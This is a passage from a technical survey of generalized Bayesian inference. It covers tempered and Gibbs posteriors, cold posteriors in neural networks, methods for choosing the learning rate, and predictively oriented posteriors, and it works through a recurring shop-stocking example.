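The stocking example suggests that tempering with a fixed $\eta$ becomes irrelevant to forecasts as data accumulate. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove this in general in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. They compare the averaged forecast of a power posterior with the plug-in forecast, which uses only the maximum likelihood estimate. As $n$ grows, the total variation distance between the two forecasts, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to the same event, goes to zero uniformly over all $\eta$ between any two fixed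 positive numbers.

The proof mainly requires the posterior to concentrate around a single best parameter, and the model doesn't have to be correct. The result also covers Gibbs posteriors whose parameters index a forecasting model. The learning rate can fall with $n$, as long as $\eta n$ still goes to infinity.

In their simulations with a normal mean, they varied $\eta$ from 0.01 to 100 over 1,000 data sets. Forecasts were almost equally accurate at every $\eta$ above a threshold, which fell as the sample grew. Searching for the $\eta$ that predicts best is then ill-posed. Cross-validation on small samples mostly chose an extreme, either the prior alone or the plug-in forecast. Forecasts from a misspecified linear regression were also insensitive to $\eta$ in larger samples.

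This is consistent with the regression experiment. Grünwald and van Ommen found large errors in samples of around 100 with 50 or more covariates, before the posterior had concentrated. In larger samples, standard Bayes recovered and a smaller $\eta$ no longer helped. McLatchie and colleagues accept that tempering can improve forecasts in small samples. When they forecast a yes-or-no outcome, some data sets still had a clearly best $\eta$ at $n=100$.

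They also warn against treating the plug-in forecast as a safe default. An event with probability 0.6 has about a 1% chance of never occurring in five trials. The plug-in forecast then gives the event probability zero, which is the worst possible forecast under log loss. Any finite $\eta$ avoids this.

The theorem does not cover coarsened posteriors, because their effective sample size stays below $\alpha$ and so they never concentrate. Coarsening can therefore have a lasting effect on the shop's order, unlike a fixed $\eta$. McLatchie and colleagues do not establish which hierarchical models their result covers.

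They conclude that if the best single model gives badly calibrated forecasts, the tempered forecast will be badly calibrated too, as in the shop example. They cite a remedy from Wu and Martin, who raise the model's density to the power $\eta$ in the forecast as well as in the posterior. For the shop at $\eta=1/9$, raising the density of $N(\theta,1)$ to that power and normalizing gives $N(\theta,9)$. The stock after 100 days is then 3.86, almost exactly right. Tempering only the posterior with the same $\eta$ gave 1.34, so the correction comes from changing the forecast. The remedy works so well here because the model has the right shape and only its scale is wrong.

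### Cold posteriors in neural networks

Tempering with $\eta$ above 1 gives the data more weight than Bayes' rule does. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting posteriors cold because $1/\eta$ corresponds to temperature in physics. Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found in *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that cold posteriors gave clearly better predictions than $\eta=1$. Averaging over the posterior at $\eta=1$ even did worse than using a single network with ordinary training. Unlike the power posteriors above, theirs raise the prior to the same power as the likelihood. For a normal prior, this is equivalent to tempering the likelihood alone and dividing the prior variance by $\eta$.

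One explanation, given by Aitchison (2021) in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, is that the creators of benchmark data sets often keep only images on which several people agree. If a model gives the label "cat" probability $p$, three independent labellers all choose it with probability $p^3$. The correct likelihood for such an image is therefore the usual one raised to the third power. On this account, the standard analysis underuses the data, and setting $\eta=3$ corrects the misspecified likelihood.

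Another explanation is data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image. This makes it unclear how many observations the likelihood should count. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) ran very long simulations of the exact posterior and found little evidence of the effect without augmentation.

The prior may also explain why $\eta$ above 1 can work best. In logistic regression, de Heide and colleagues found this even with a correct model, when the prior was centred on zero but the best coefficients were far from it. A larger $\eta$ reduces the influence of such a prior. Priors on network weights are usually centred on zero for convenience, and nobody knows in advance how large the best weights are.

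McLatchie and colleagues see the cold posterior effect as an instance of the pattern in their simulations, where forecasts improve as $\eta$ rises and then level off. This would explain the networks' behaviour if, at $\eta=1$, they have too few data per weight for their forecasts to have levelled off. But levelling off is a weaker finding than a large gain from raising $\eta$ above 1. The theorem also doesn't apply to neural networks, because many different settings of the weights give the same predictions, so the posterior has no single parameter to concentrate on. McLatchie and colleagues say that the theorem's assumptions never hold for these networks, which they list among the cases still to be resolved.

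## Setting the learning rate

Values of $\eta$ both below and above 1 can be useful, so anyone using a power or Gibbs posterior needs a way to choose it. The loss alone can't determine $\eta$, because multiplying the loss by a positive constant changes the posterior's spread but not the best $\theta$. Putting a prior on $\eta$ doesn't help either, because if the losses are positive, $e^{-\eta L_n(\theta)}$ is largest at $\eta=0$ for every $\theta$. Treating it as a likelihood for $\eta$ would therefore favor ignoring the data.

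Choosing $\eta$ therefore requires a further criterion, and most rules use the posterior's spread. In large samples with one parameter, the Gibbs posterior has variance $1/(\eta nV)$ and the estimate has the sandwich variance $J/(nV^2)$, where $V$ is now the curvature of the expected loss and $J$ is the variance of the loss's slope. The two variances are equal when $\eta=V/J$, which is 1/9 for the shop's model.

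### What the main rules match

Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, match the information that an analyst expects to gain from one observation. They measure the gain by how much the observation changes the slope of the log density of $\theta$, squared and averaged over the prior. Raising the likelihood to the power $\eta$ multiplies this gain by $\eta^2$. They set $\eta$ so that the expected gain under the true distribution equals the gain from an ordinary update if the KL-closest model were true. For a normal mean with an assumed variance of 1 and a true variance of $\sigma^2$, this gives

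$$\eta^2=\frac{1+D}{\sigma^2+D},$$

where $D$ is the average squared distance between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ under the prior. The shop has $\sigma^2=9$ and $D=100$, so $\eta=0.96$. A tighter prior would lower $\eta$, but never below 1/3, and at 1/3 a 95% interval still covers $\theta^*$ only 74% of the time in large samples.

The same gap appears in their count example, where the mean is 3.33 and the variance is 14.44, although the Poisson model requires the two to be equal. Their formula gives $\eta\approx0.68$, but matching the sampling variance would require $\eta=3.33/14.44\approx0.23$.

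Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, start from the Bayesian bootstrap, whose draws have the sandwich covariance in large samples. The rule compares the inverse of that covariance with the inverse covariance of the Gibbs posterior, and sets $\eta$ so that their diagonals have the same sum:

$$\eta=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(VJ^{-1}V)}{\mathrm{tr}(V)}.$$

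Here $V$ and $J$ are matrices and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With one parameter, the formula reduces to $V/J$.

Syring and Martin proposed in 2019 to tune the coverage of credible regions directly:

1. Resample the observations with replacement to create many bootstrap data sets.
2. For a trial value of $\eta$, compute a 95% credible region from each of them.
3. Count how many regions contain the estimate from the original data, which stands in for $\theta^*$.
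4. Raise $\eta$ if the share is above 95%, lower it if the share is below, and go back to step 2.

### Wu and Martin's comparison

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested these three rules and SafeBayes, which chooses $\eta$ by sequential prediction. Their first test, like the shop's problem, used a normal model with a fixed, wrong variance. All four rules did well when the assumed variance was nearly right. As the true variance grew relative to the assumed one, coverage fell under SafeBayes and the information-gain rule but stayed at 95% under the other two.

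Their second test was a linear regression with four coefficients. The model assumes constant noise, but the true noise depends on the first covariate. In the most uneven version, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for the top 5% of that covariate's values, 0.01 for the bottom 5% and 0.1 in between. The table gives averages over 1,000 data sets, with coverage measured for a joint 95% region for all four coefficients.

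| Rule | $\eta$, 100 observations | Coverage | $\eta$, 400 observations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

The bootstrap rule of Lyddon and colleagues worked with one parameter but did worst with four parameters. But the posterior means were equally accurate under all four rules, with a mean squared error of 0.07 at 100 observations and 0.02 at 400, so the choice of rule would hardly affect a decision that needs only the coefficients' posterior means.

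In the mildest version of this test, coverage was between 89% and 95% for every rule. With heavy-tailed noise, it was between 94% and 97% for three of the rules and between 81% and 94% for the bootstrap rule. Skewed noise did little harm to coverage under any of the rules.

All the rules failed in the third test. The aim was to estimate the improvement on a medical measure above which patients are more likely than not to feel better. Wu and Martin fitted a logistic curve, but the true curve was a mixture of two normal distribution functions. In the most severe version, 95% intervals covered the true threshold 73 to 75% of the time with 100 patients, and only 23 to 29% with 400. The best-fitting logistic curve crosses 50% in the wrong place. Changing $\eta$ mainly changes the width of the interval around that place, and coverage falls as more data narrow the interval.

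Even a rule for setting the learning rate that gives exactly the right coverage of the KL-closest parameter would not be enough here. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) points out that guarantees about that parameter don't establish how it relates to the quantity of interest.

Wu and Martin then dropped the logistic model and built a Gibbs posterior for the threshold from classification errors. With Syring and Martin's rule, coverage was between 93% and 97% in every setting. With SafeBayes, which gave values of $\eta$ close to 1, it was between 59% and 83%. But the rule with better coverage didn't always have the lower error. In the most severe setting with 400 patients, the mean squared error was 0.187 with Syring and Martin's $\eta$ of 0.23, and 0.080 with SafeBayes. A small $\eta$ gives more weight to the prior, which was uniform over the range of the data and probably pulled the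 estimate towards the middle of that range. In the mildest setting with 400 patients, Syring and Martin's rule had the lower error, 0.033 compared with 0.048.

### One number for a whole covariance matrix

With several parameters, the posterior covariance is $V^{-1}/(\eta n)$ and the sandwich covariance is $V^{-1}JV^{-1}/n$. Changing $\eta$ multiplies every entry of the posterior covariance by the same factor, so the two matrices can match only if $J$ is a multiple of $V$.

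Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, describes a simple case in which no single learning rate gives correct coverage for both parameters. The data are pairs of independent measurements with variances 1 and 5, and the loss treats both variances as 1. Intervals for the first mean have correct coverage at $\eta=1$, and those for the second at $\eta=1/5$. The rule of Lyddon and colleagues averages the two rates to get 0.6. With this rate, 95% intervals cover the first mean 99% of the time and the second only 74%. The average depends most on the directions with the least noise, which helps explain the rule's poor coverage in the regression test. Estimating $J$ from a small sample probably lowered coverage further, since coverage rose from 38% to 69% as the sample grew.

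Onizuka's own rule compares the slopes of two log densities, those of the posterior's large-sample normal approximation and of a normal distribution with the sandwich covariance. It minimizes the expected squared difference between the slopes, weighted by a matrix $M$, which leads to

$$\eta=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(VM)}{\mathrm{tr}(JM)}.$$

If $M$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ is never larger than under the bootstrap rule. With variances 1 and 5, $\eta$ is 1/3, which raises coverage of the second mean to 87%, still below 95%. In a regression with uneven noise and 100 observations, coverage was 92% with this rule and 45% with the bootstrap rule.

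For a Poisson regression on the publication counts of 915 biochemists, choosing $\eta$ and sampling the posterior took under two seconds with either of these formulas and 26 minutes with Syring and Martin's rule. Onizuka adds that Syring and Martin's rule can give different posteriors for 90% and 95% intervals, because it tunes $\eta$ to one coverage level at a time.

Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, keeps a single number but tunes it to a single quantity $g(\theta)$. If $g$ is the sum of the two means above, the right rate is $2/6=1/3$. The infinitesimal jackknife estimates how the posterior mean of $g$ would respond to a small change in one observation's weight. That response is $-\eta$ times the posterior covariance between $g$ and the observation's loss, which an analyst can compute from posterior draws.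 Adding up the squared responses, after subtracting their average, estimates the sampling variance of the posterior mean. The update is then

$$\eta_{\text{new}}=\eta\times\frac{\text{posterior variance of }g}{\text{estimated sampling variance}}.$$

In the shop example, $g$ is $\theta$ itself and the prior is wide enough to ignore. The covariance between $\theta$ and day $i$'s loss is $-(y_i-\bar y)/(\eta n)$, so the estimated sampling variance is $\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2/n^2\approx9/n$. The posterior variance is $1/(\eta n)$, so the update gives 1/9 from any starting value of $\eta$.

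The basic method needs two posterior fits, while Syring and Martin's rule needed a median of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 in Tanaka's experiments, depending on the design. Tanaka's method also works for pinball loss, where averaging second derivatives gives zero because each loss is piecewise linear. Its coverage was generally close to 95%, but somewhat low for quantile regression in small samples. For the shop's Gibbs posterior over stock levels, the target learning rate is $0.0585/0.09=0.65$. This widens the interval around the order but leaves the order itself near 3.84.

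It is also possible to correct the whole matrix by changing the loss. Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023), in *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference*, take the average slope $m(\theta)$ of the original loss over the data and an estimate $W(\theta)$ of the covariance of the individual slopes. Their new loss is

$$\frac n2\,m(\theta)^\top W(\theta)^{-1}m(\theta)+\frac12\log|W(\theta)| .$$

In large samples the posterior still concentrates where the average slope is zero, but the curvature per observation there is $VJ^{-1}V$, the inverse of the sandwich. The posterior therefore has the right covariance at $\eta=1$. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies $m$ by 100 and $W$ by 10,000, so the posterior doesn't change. However, the update is not coherent, because $W$ depends on all the data at once and updating in batches can give a different posterior from a single update. The theory also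 requires a fixed number of parameters and a loss that is smooth on average.

A cruder correction replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the sandwich covariance. Frazier and colleagues warn that this can be inaccurate in small samples, when the original posterior may be far from normal.

### Choosing $\eta$ by its predictions

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, show how to get a posterior over $\eta$ itself by using held-out data. They compute the power posterior for $\theta$ from training data and then judge each $\eta$ by how well that posterior forecasts a separate calibration set. The forecast density of the calibration data acts as the likelihood for $\eta$. They define it in two ways:

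- The pooled version forecasts all the calibration data jointly, with the same $\theta$ for every observation. With enough calibration data, it favours the $\eta$ that gives the KL-closest parameter the highest posterior density.
- The product version forecasts each observation separately and multiplies the densities. It favours the $\eta$ with the best forecast for a single new observation.

The two versions give the shop very different learning rates. After 100 training days, the pooled version favours a posterior standard deviation equal to the distance between the sample average and the true mean. A typical distance of 0.3 gives $\eta=1/9$, but a distance of 0.1 gives $\eta=1$ and a distance of 0.6 gives $\eta=1/36$. The product version favours a forecast variance of about 9, which requires $\eta\approx1/870$, the value that gave the right order in the earlier discussion of tempering.

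Zafar and Nicholls (2024) suggested choosing $\eta$ with a posterior predictive check instead of held-out data. The check compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model, and their rule takes the smallest $\eta$ at which it doesn't reject the model. Le (2026) proves in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* that the rule can't work for normal linear models with standard uninformative priors.

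Suppose the variance is fixed, as in the shop's model, and the prior is flat. The check compares the spread of the observed data around the posterior mean with the spread of simulated data around the $\theta$ that generated them. Neither spread depends on $\eta$, so the p-value is the same for every $\eta$. After 100 days, the shop's sum of squared deviations is about 900, compared with about 100 under the model, so the check rejects every $\eta$.

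If the model also learns the variance, the p-value does vary with $\eta$ but no longer depends on the data, so an analyst could work out which $\eta$ will be chosen, usually the smallest on the grid, before collecting any data. In Le's simulations, the resulting 90% forecast intervals covered 97 to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from held-out selection. Le doesn't dispute Zafar and Nicholls's promising results with a more complex model of how word meanings change.

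Alexopoulos and Demiris (2025), in *On robust Bayesian causal inference*, choose $\eta$ by scoring the quantity they want to estimate, the effect $\tau$ of a treatment or policy. Let $\hat\tau$ be the posterior mean and $[l,u]$ the central interval with probability $1-\alpha$. The score, which should be low, is

$$(\hat\tau-\tau)^2+(u-l)+\frac2\alpha\,(\text{distance by which the interval misses }\tau).$$

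The last two terms equal the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends, multiplied by $2/\alpha$. For a correct normal model, the expected score is lowest at $\eta=1$. The formula contains the true effect, which we cannot observe directly because we never see the same unit both with and without the treatment. The rule therefore depends on a good proxy for that effect.

The best $\eta$ also depends on which quantity the shop scores. It would be 1/9 on average if the shop scored its interval for mean demand, but close to 1/870 after 100 days if it scored its interval for the next day's demand.

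### When correct coverage improves a decision

Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, links the posterior's spread to frequentist risk, the average loss from decisions over repeated data sets. Müller shows that when the target is the parameter value that brings the model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence, replacing the posterior with a normal distribution centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, with the sandwich covariance, generally lowers this risk in large samples.

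This is because, in large samples, the estimate behaves like a single normal observation with mean $\theta^*$ and the sandwich matrix as its covariance. Someone who uses another covariance solves a slightly different decision problem.

Suppose that after 100 days the shop must choose a single estimate of its long-run average demand, and guessing too low costs nine times as much as guessing too high. The best estimate is the 0.9 quantile of the posterior for $\theta$. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the shop adds 0.13 to its sample average. With the sandwich value of 0.3, it adds 0.38, and the expected loss over repeated samples falls by a third, from 0.079 to 0.053. At $\eta=1/9$ the power posterior also has a standard deviation of almost exactly 0.3 and gives the same improvement.

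The gain depends on the loss being asymmetric. Under squared error, the shop would report the posterior mean, which the correction doesn't move.

Müller's result is about $\theta^*$. *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes up the corresponding question for forecasts. The two questions can have different answers, as the shop's daily order shows. At $\eta=1/9$ the posterior variance of $\theta$ is right, but the order is still only 1.34 because the model misspecifies the variance of daily demand, which $\eta$ doesn't change. Regret falls only from 0.264 to 0.252.

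For the commitment about average demand, the posterior's spread is the only spread that affects the decision. Its two expected losses, 0.079 and 0.053, are one-tenth of the stocking problem's 0.79 and 0.53, because the model understates both the daily spread and the spread of the average by a factor of three.

Wu and Martin ended their comparison by asking whether some choice of $\eta$ could give forecast quantiles the right coverage. Such a choice exists for the shop, but only by making the posterior for $\theta$ far too wide. The table shows the result of each rule after 100 days with average demand near zero.

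| Rule | What it aims at | $\eta$ | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Sequential prediction with single draws of $\theta$ | 1 | 1.29 |
| Holmes and Walker | Information gain | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Lyddon and colleagues, Onizuka, Tanaka | Posterior spread, and through it coverage | 1/9 | 1.34 |
| Syring and Martin | Coverage | 1/9 | 1.34 |
| Lee and colleagues, product version | Prediction of new observations | 1/870 | 3.84 |
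| Lowest pinball loss on held-out days | The decision | 1/870 | 3.84 |

Only the last rule uses the shop's own loss. The product version reaches the same order because widening $N(\theta,1)$ happens to reproduce the true shape of demand. If demand were skewed, the $\eta$ with the best overall forecast could give the wrong 0.9 quantile, so the shop should tune $\eta$ on the pinball loss. Even then, no $\eta$ makes the forecast narrower than the model's own distribution, so a shop whose model overstates the variance would have to adjust the order directly.

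## Scoring the averaged prediction

The shop decides how much to stock using a forecast averaged over the posterior. The ELBO and the Gibbs objective instead measure the loss of each parameter's own forecast, then average those losses over the posterior. This difference hardly matters when the model is correct, but it can determine whether the posterior collapses onto a single parameter when the model is wrong.

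### The average of the losses and the loss of the average

Let $S(p,x)$ be a proper scoring rule for a forecast $p$ when the outcome is $x$, with lower scores better. The log score, for example, is $-\log p(x)$. Write $p_\theta$ for the forecast of a single parameter and $p_q(x)=\int p(x\mid\theta)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta$ for the forecast averaged over $q$. An analyst can choose $q$ by minimizing either of two objectives:

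$$\text{average of the losses:}\qquad \eta\sum_i\mathbb E_q\big[S(p_\theta,x_i)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}),$$

$$\text{loss of the average:}\qquad \eta\sum_i S(p_q,x_i)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

With the log score and $\eta=1$, the first is the negative ELBO, and the exact posterior minimizes it. Jensen's inequality relates the two data terms:

$$-\log\mathbb E_q[p(x\mid\theta)]\;\le\;\mathbb E_q[-\log p(x\mid\theta)].$$

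As data accumulate, the KL term becomes negligible. The first objective then reduces to an average of expected losses, which can't be lower than the smallest of them, so the best $q$ puts all its mass on the best single parameter. The second reduces to the expected loss of a mixture, which can be lower than that of every model in it.

The stocking example shows how far apart the two can be. For $q=N(0,v)$ and real demand $N(0,9)$, the expected log losses per day are:

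| $v$ | Average of the losses | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.42 | 5.42 |
| 1 | 5.92 | 3.52 |
| 8 | 9.42 | 2.52 |
| 20 | 15.42 | 2.66 |

The first column of losses is lowest at $v=0$ and the second at $v=8$, where the forecast is exactly $N(0,9)$. The improvement from 5.42 to 2.52 equals the whole specification error of 2.90.

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, proves that a minimizer of the expected average log loss also minimizes the log loss of the average if and only if no mixture is closer to the truth in KL divergence than the best single model. This condition is equivalent to the central condition from safe Bayes at $\eta=1$. If $\mathbb E_g[p(x\mid\theta)/p(x\mid\theta^*)]$ is at most 1 for every $\theta$, then no mixture does better than the best single model, by Jensen's inequality. If the expectation exceeds 1 for some $\theta$, mixing a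 little of that model into the best one lowers the log loss.

SafeBayes lowers $\eta$ to make the posterior concentrate, but Masegosa regards concentration on one model as the main reason Bayesian forecasts do badly when the model is wrong. The better approach depends on the task, because a mixture with a better log score can have a worse mean than the best single model, as in the earlier regression example.

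### Three ways to approach the second objective

Masegosa starts from the average of the losses and subtracts part of the gap that Jensen's inequality leaves:

$$\mathbb E_g[-\log p_q(x)]\;\le\;\mathbb E_q\,\mathbb E_g[-\log p(x\mid\theta)]-\mathbb E_g\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}_q\big(p(x\mid\theta)\big)}{2\max_\theta p(x\mid\theta)^2}\right].$$

The last term is large when the models in $q$ assign very different probabilities to the data. It is zero if $q$ puts all its mass on one model, so the minimum of the right-hand side is at most the loss of the best single model. The resulting forecast is therefore at least as good as the one the exact posterior approaches. The practical algorithm replaces expectations under $g$ with averages over the data and adds the usual KL penalty.

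"At least as good" can mean no better, as it does in the shop's problem. The variance term there is at most 1/8 of a nat, and it always grows more slowly than the average loss as $q$ spreads out. The bound is therefore still lowest at $\theta=0$, and the order stays at 1.28. A version with a tighter bound does better in a similar example, a linear regression that assumes too little noise. There the fitted posterior spreads out the intercept, which widens the forecast.

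The experiments used small neural networks to classify images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and to predict the lower half of an image from the upper half. The variance term generally improved the log loss on test data, and the tighter version improved it further. The exception was classification on CIFAR-10, where no variational method beat a single fitted network. Small ensembles of networks did best overall. Masegosa gave all members of an ensemble the same starting weights and the same batches of data, so only the variance term could make them differ.

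PAC$^m$-Bayes, which Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon published in 2022, draws $m$ parameters from $q$, averages their forecasts and takes the log loss of that average:

$$\mathbb E_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m\sim q}\left[-\log\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m p(x\mid\theta_j)\right].$$

With $m=1$, this is the loss in the ELBO. As $m$ grows, it falls towards the loss of the averaged prediction, so intermediate values of $m$ give a compromise between the two objectives.

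Lai and Yao's predictive variational inference (2024) scores the averaged forecast directly but searches only a convenient family of distributions. It can also penalize distance from the exact posterior instead of the prior. In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025), McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues object that penalizing distance from the posterior brings back the average of the losses, so the result is not fully suited to either prediction or parameter estimation. In the stocking example, if $q$ has to be normal and both data terms have weight 1, the forecast variance $w$ solves $w^2+w-9=0$ in the limit, which gives $w=2.54$. The shop orders 2.04, between 1.28 and 3.84, and its regret is 0.12 instead of 0.265.

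### Direct loss minimization for Gaussian processes

The analyst can also put the loss of the final prediction into the objective. *Direct Loss Minimization for Sparse Gaussian Processes* (Wei, Sheth and Khardon, 2020) studies this approach for Gaussian processes, whose exact posterior takes time proportional to $n^3$ to compute for $n$ data points. A sparse approximation describes the unknown function by its values at $M$ chosen inputs, which reduces the time to the order of $M^2n$. The approximate posterior for those values is $N(m,V)$, which gives the function a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $v_i$ at data point $i$.

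For regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the ELBO charges each observation

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2+v_i}{2\sigma^2},$$

while the direct log-loss objective charges

$$\tfrac12\log\big(2\pi(\sigma^2+v_i)\big)+\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{2(\sigma^2+v_i)} .$$

A larger $v_i$ can only increase the loss on point $i$ in the ELBO, but in the direct version it lowers that loss when the squared error exceeds the forecast variance. Both objectives add $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the prior, so $\beta$ plays the role of $1/\eta$.

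If the analyst cares about squared error, the objective becomes

$$\tfrac12\sum_i(\mu_i-y_i)^2+\tfrac\beta2\,m^\top K^{-1}m,$$

where $K$ is the prior covariance of the function values. The matrix $V$ no longer affects the data term, so the KL penalty simply sets it equal to $K$. The predictions can be excellent, but the posterior's spread then carries no information from the data.

The result is worse if the shop uses its pinball loss in this way. With a normal $q$, its order approaches the correct 3.84, but many combinations of mean and variance lead to that order. The KL term selects the combination closest to the prior. That combination is about $N(-5.4,\,51)$, so the shop would order the right amount from a forecast of negative average demand.

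Wei and colleagues ran 16 comparisons, with four data sets each for regression under log loss, regression under squared error, classification, and counts. The baselines were ordinary variational inference and a reweighted version of it. They chose $\beta$ on validation data for both the reweighted version and the direct method. They tried two variants of the direct method. One learned the settings of the Gaussian process together with the posterior, and the other took those settings from ordinary variational inference.

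| Task | Result on four data sets |
|---|---|
| Regression, log loss | Joint version best on three, fixed version best on the fourth |
| Regression, squared error | Joint version best on three, fixed version best on the fourth |
| Classification, log loss | Clear gain on one, small differences on three |
| Counts, log loss | Joint version best on three, fixed version equal or better on the fourth |

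On data from a robot arm, directly minimizing squared error led to a lower squared error than directly minimizing log loss, so matching the objective to the task helped. Reweighting was clearly better than ordinary variational inference in the same test, but the direct method was better still. The best $\beta$ was usually below 1, though it was above 1 for every method on one data set with only 691 training examples.

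In a classification task with about two million flight records, the direct method had a lower log loss than variational inference when both used the same $\beta$ (0.1, 1 or 10). Without the exact posterior for comparison, we can't tell whether these gains come from correcting a wrong model or from using the approximation better.

The log-loss objective is harder to optimize when $\mathbb E_q[p(y_i\mid\theta)]$ has no formula, as with counts, because the logarithm of a simulated average gives biased gradients. Wei and colleagues prove that the optimization still converges with high probability if the number of draws grows roughly with the square of the step number, although a fixed 10 draws worked well for counts. They also devised an unbiased estimate. On the flight data, it matched exact gradients with 10 draws, while the biased estimate needed 100. But the unbiased estimate's draws took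 so long to generate that the biased estimate was the better choice in practice.

### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie and colleagues drop the restriction to a convenient family of distributions. Their predictively oriented posterior minimizes the loss of the averaged prediction over all distributions on $\theta$, and the loss can be any proper scoring rule. They compare this to how cosmologists treat the expansion rate of the universe, where the standard model's prediction conflicts with direct measurements. More data of the same kind would not make anyone surer of the best-fitting version of that model, but an ordinary posterior would keep narrowing around it.

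For the log score, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$q(\theta)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,\exp\left\{\eta\sum_i\frac{p(x_i\mid\theta)}{p_q(x_i)}\right\}.$$

A parameter gains weight by giving high density to observations that are unlikely under the current averaged prediction. Because $q$ appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved to find the posterior.

The limit depends on what mixtures of the models can do:

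- If the model is correct, the posterior concentrates on the true parameter.
- If the model is wrong but no mixture beats the best single model, it concentrates there, as a Gibbs posterior does. McLatchie and colleagues call this trivial misspecification, however large the error.
- If some mixture does better, the forecast approaches the best mixture, and the posterior generally stays spread out.
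- If some mixture equals the true distribution, which they call convex recovery, the forecast approaches the truth. The choice of scoring rule then makes no difference in the limit.

Their main theorem compares this posterior with the Gibbs posterior for the same score, which for the log score includes the exact posterior. It states that when some mixture beats every single model, the predictively oriented forecast has a strictly lower expected divergence from the truth once $n$ is large enough. The conditions are:

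- The score is convex in the forecast, and observations are independent.
- The average score on the data approaches its expectation uniformly over all mixtures. Scores that compare distributions through a bounded kernel satisfy an alternative condition, while the log score needs extra restrictions.
- The prior gives enough probability to parameters near the best one, and the best mixing distribution has a finite KL divergence from the prior. A separate argument covers mixtures of finitely many models that reproduce the truth.
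- Different parameters give different forecasts, which vary continuously with $\theta$.
- The total weight on the average score, $\eta n$, grows like $\sqrt n$ up to logarithmic factors, instead of like $n$.

Let $G$ be the gap in divergence between the best single model and the best mixture. The proof has three steps:

1. The new posterior minimizes a penalized score, so its expected divergence exceeds that of the best mixture by at most a term that shrinks to zero. For large enough $n$, this term is below $G/4$.
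2. The Gibbs posterior concentrates on the best single model, so for large enough $n$ its divergence is at most $G/4$ below that model's.
3. The difference between the two forecasts is therefore at least $G/2$.

The required sample size depends on $G$, which nobody knows in advance. If mixing helps only slightly, the advantage may appear only in very large samples. The theorem concerns the chosen score, so it doesn't guarantee a better decision under a different loss. When the model is correct and the score meets the kernel condition, the expected drop in accuracy relative to the Gibbs posterior is at most of order $\log n/\sqrt n$.

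### The right order, and a case where mixing can't help

In the stocking example, the limiting posterior under the log score is $N(0,8)$, so the forecast is $N(0,9)$ and the order is 3.84, which has zero regret. At this posterior, the expected ratio $p(x\mid\theta)/p_q(x)$ equals 1 for every $\theta$, so giving more weight to any value of $\theta$ would not improve the forecast.

The shop orders the right amount, even though it never entered its costs, because the whole forecast is right. Unlike a Gibbs posterior for the 0.9 quantile, this forecast would still be usable if the costs changed.

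After 100 days with a sample mean of 0 and a sample variance of 9, the best normal $q$ at $\eta=1$ leads to an order of 3.86. If the shop instead set the total weight to exactly $\sqrt n/\log n$, its 100 days would count as about two, and the best normal $q$ would lead to an order of 5.05. Regret would be 0.04, still far below 0.265. The theory specifies only how fast the weight should grow, so the shop would have to choose the constant.

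If real demand follows $N(0,1)$ and the model is correct, the best normal $q$ after 100 typical days has a variance of about 0.11, compared with 0.01 for the exact posterior. The forecast is then slightly too wide, which raises the order from 1.29 to 1.35 and adds only about 0.0004 to the shop's regret.

Now suppose real demand has a standard deviation of 0.5. Every mixture of the shop's models has a variance of at least 1, because averaging over $\theta$ can only add to the variance of each forecast. The best $q$ is a point mass at zero, so the forecast stays at $N(0,1)$ and the order stays at 1.28. The right order is 0.64, and ordering 1.28 makes the shop's expected loss 47% higher than necessary. The misspecification is trivial in the technical sense, even though the assumed variance is four times too large.

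In general, the method can match the real demand distribution exactly only if demand is distributed like $N(0,1)$ noise added to an independent random quantity. A learned decision rule or a Gibbs posterior for the stock level doesn't have this limitation and would give 0.64.

### Sampling with interacting particles

Standard samplers need a formula for the posterior density, at least up to a constant, and here there is none. McLatchie and colleagues instead move a set of parameter values, called particles, at the same time. For the log score, particle $j$ follows

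$$d\theta_j=\left[\nabla\log p(\theta_j)+\eta\sum_i\frac{\nabla p(x_i\mid\theta_j)}{\bar p_{-j}(x_i)}\right]dt+\sqrt2\,dB_j ,$$

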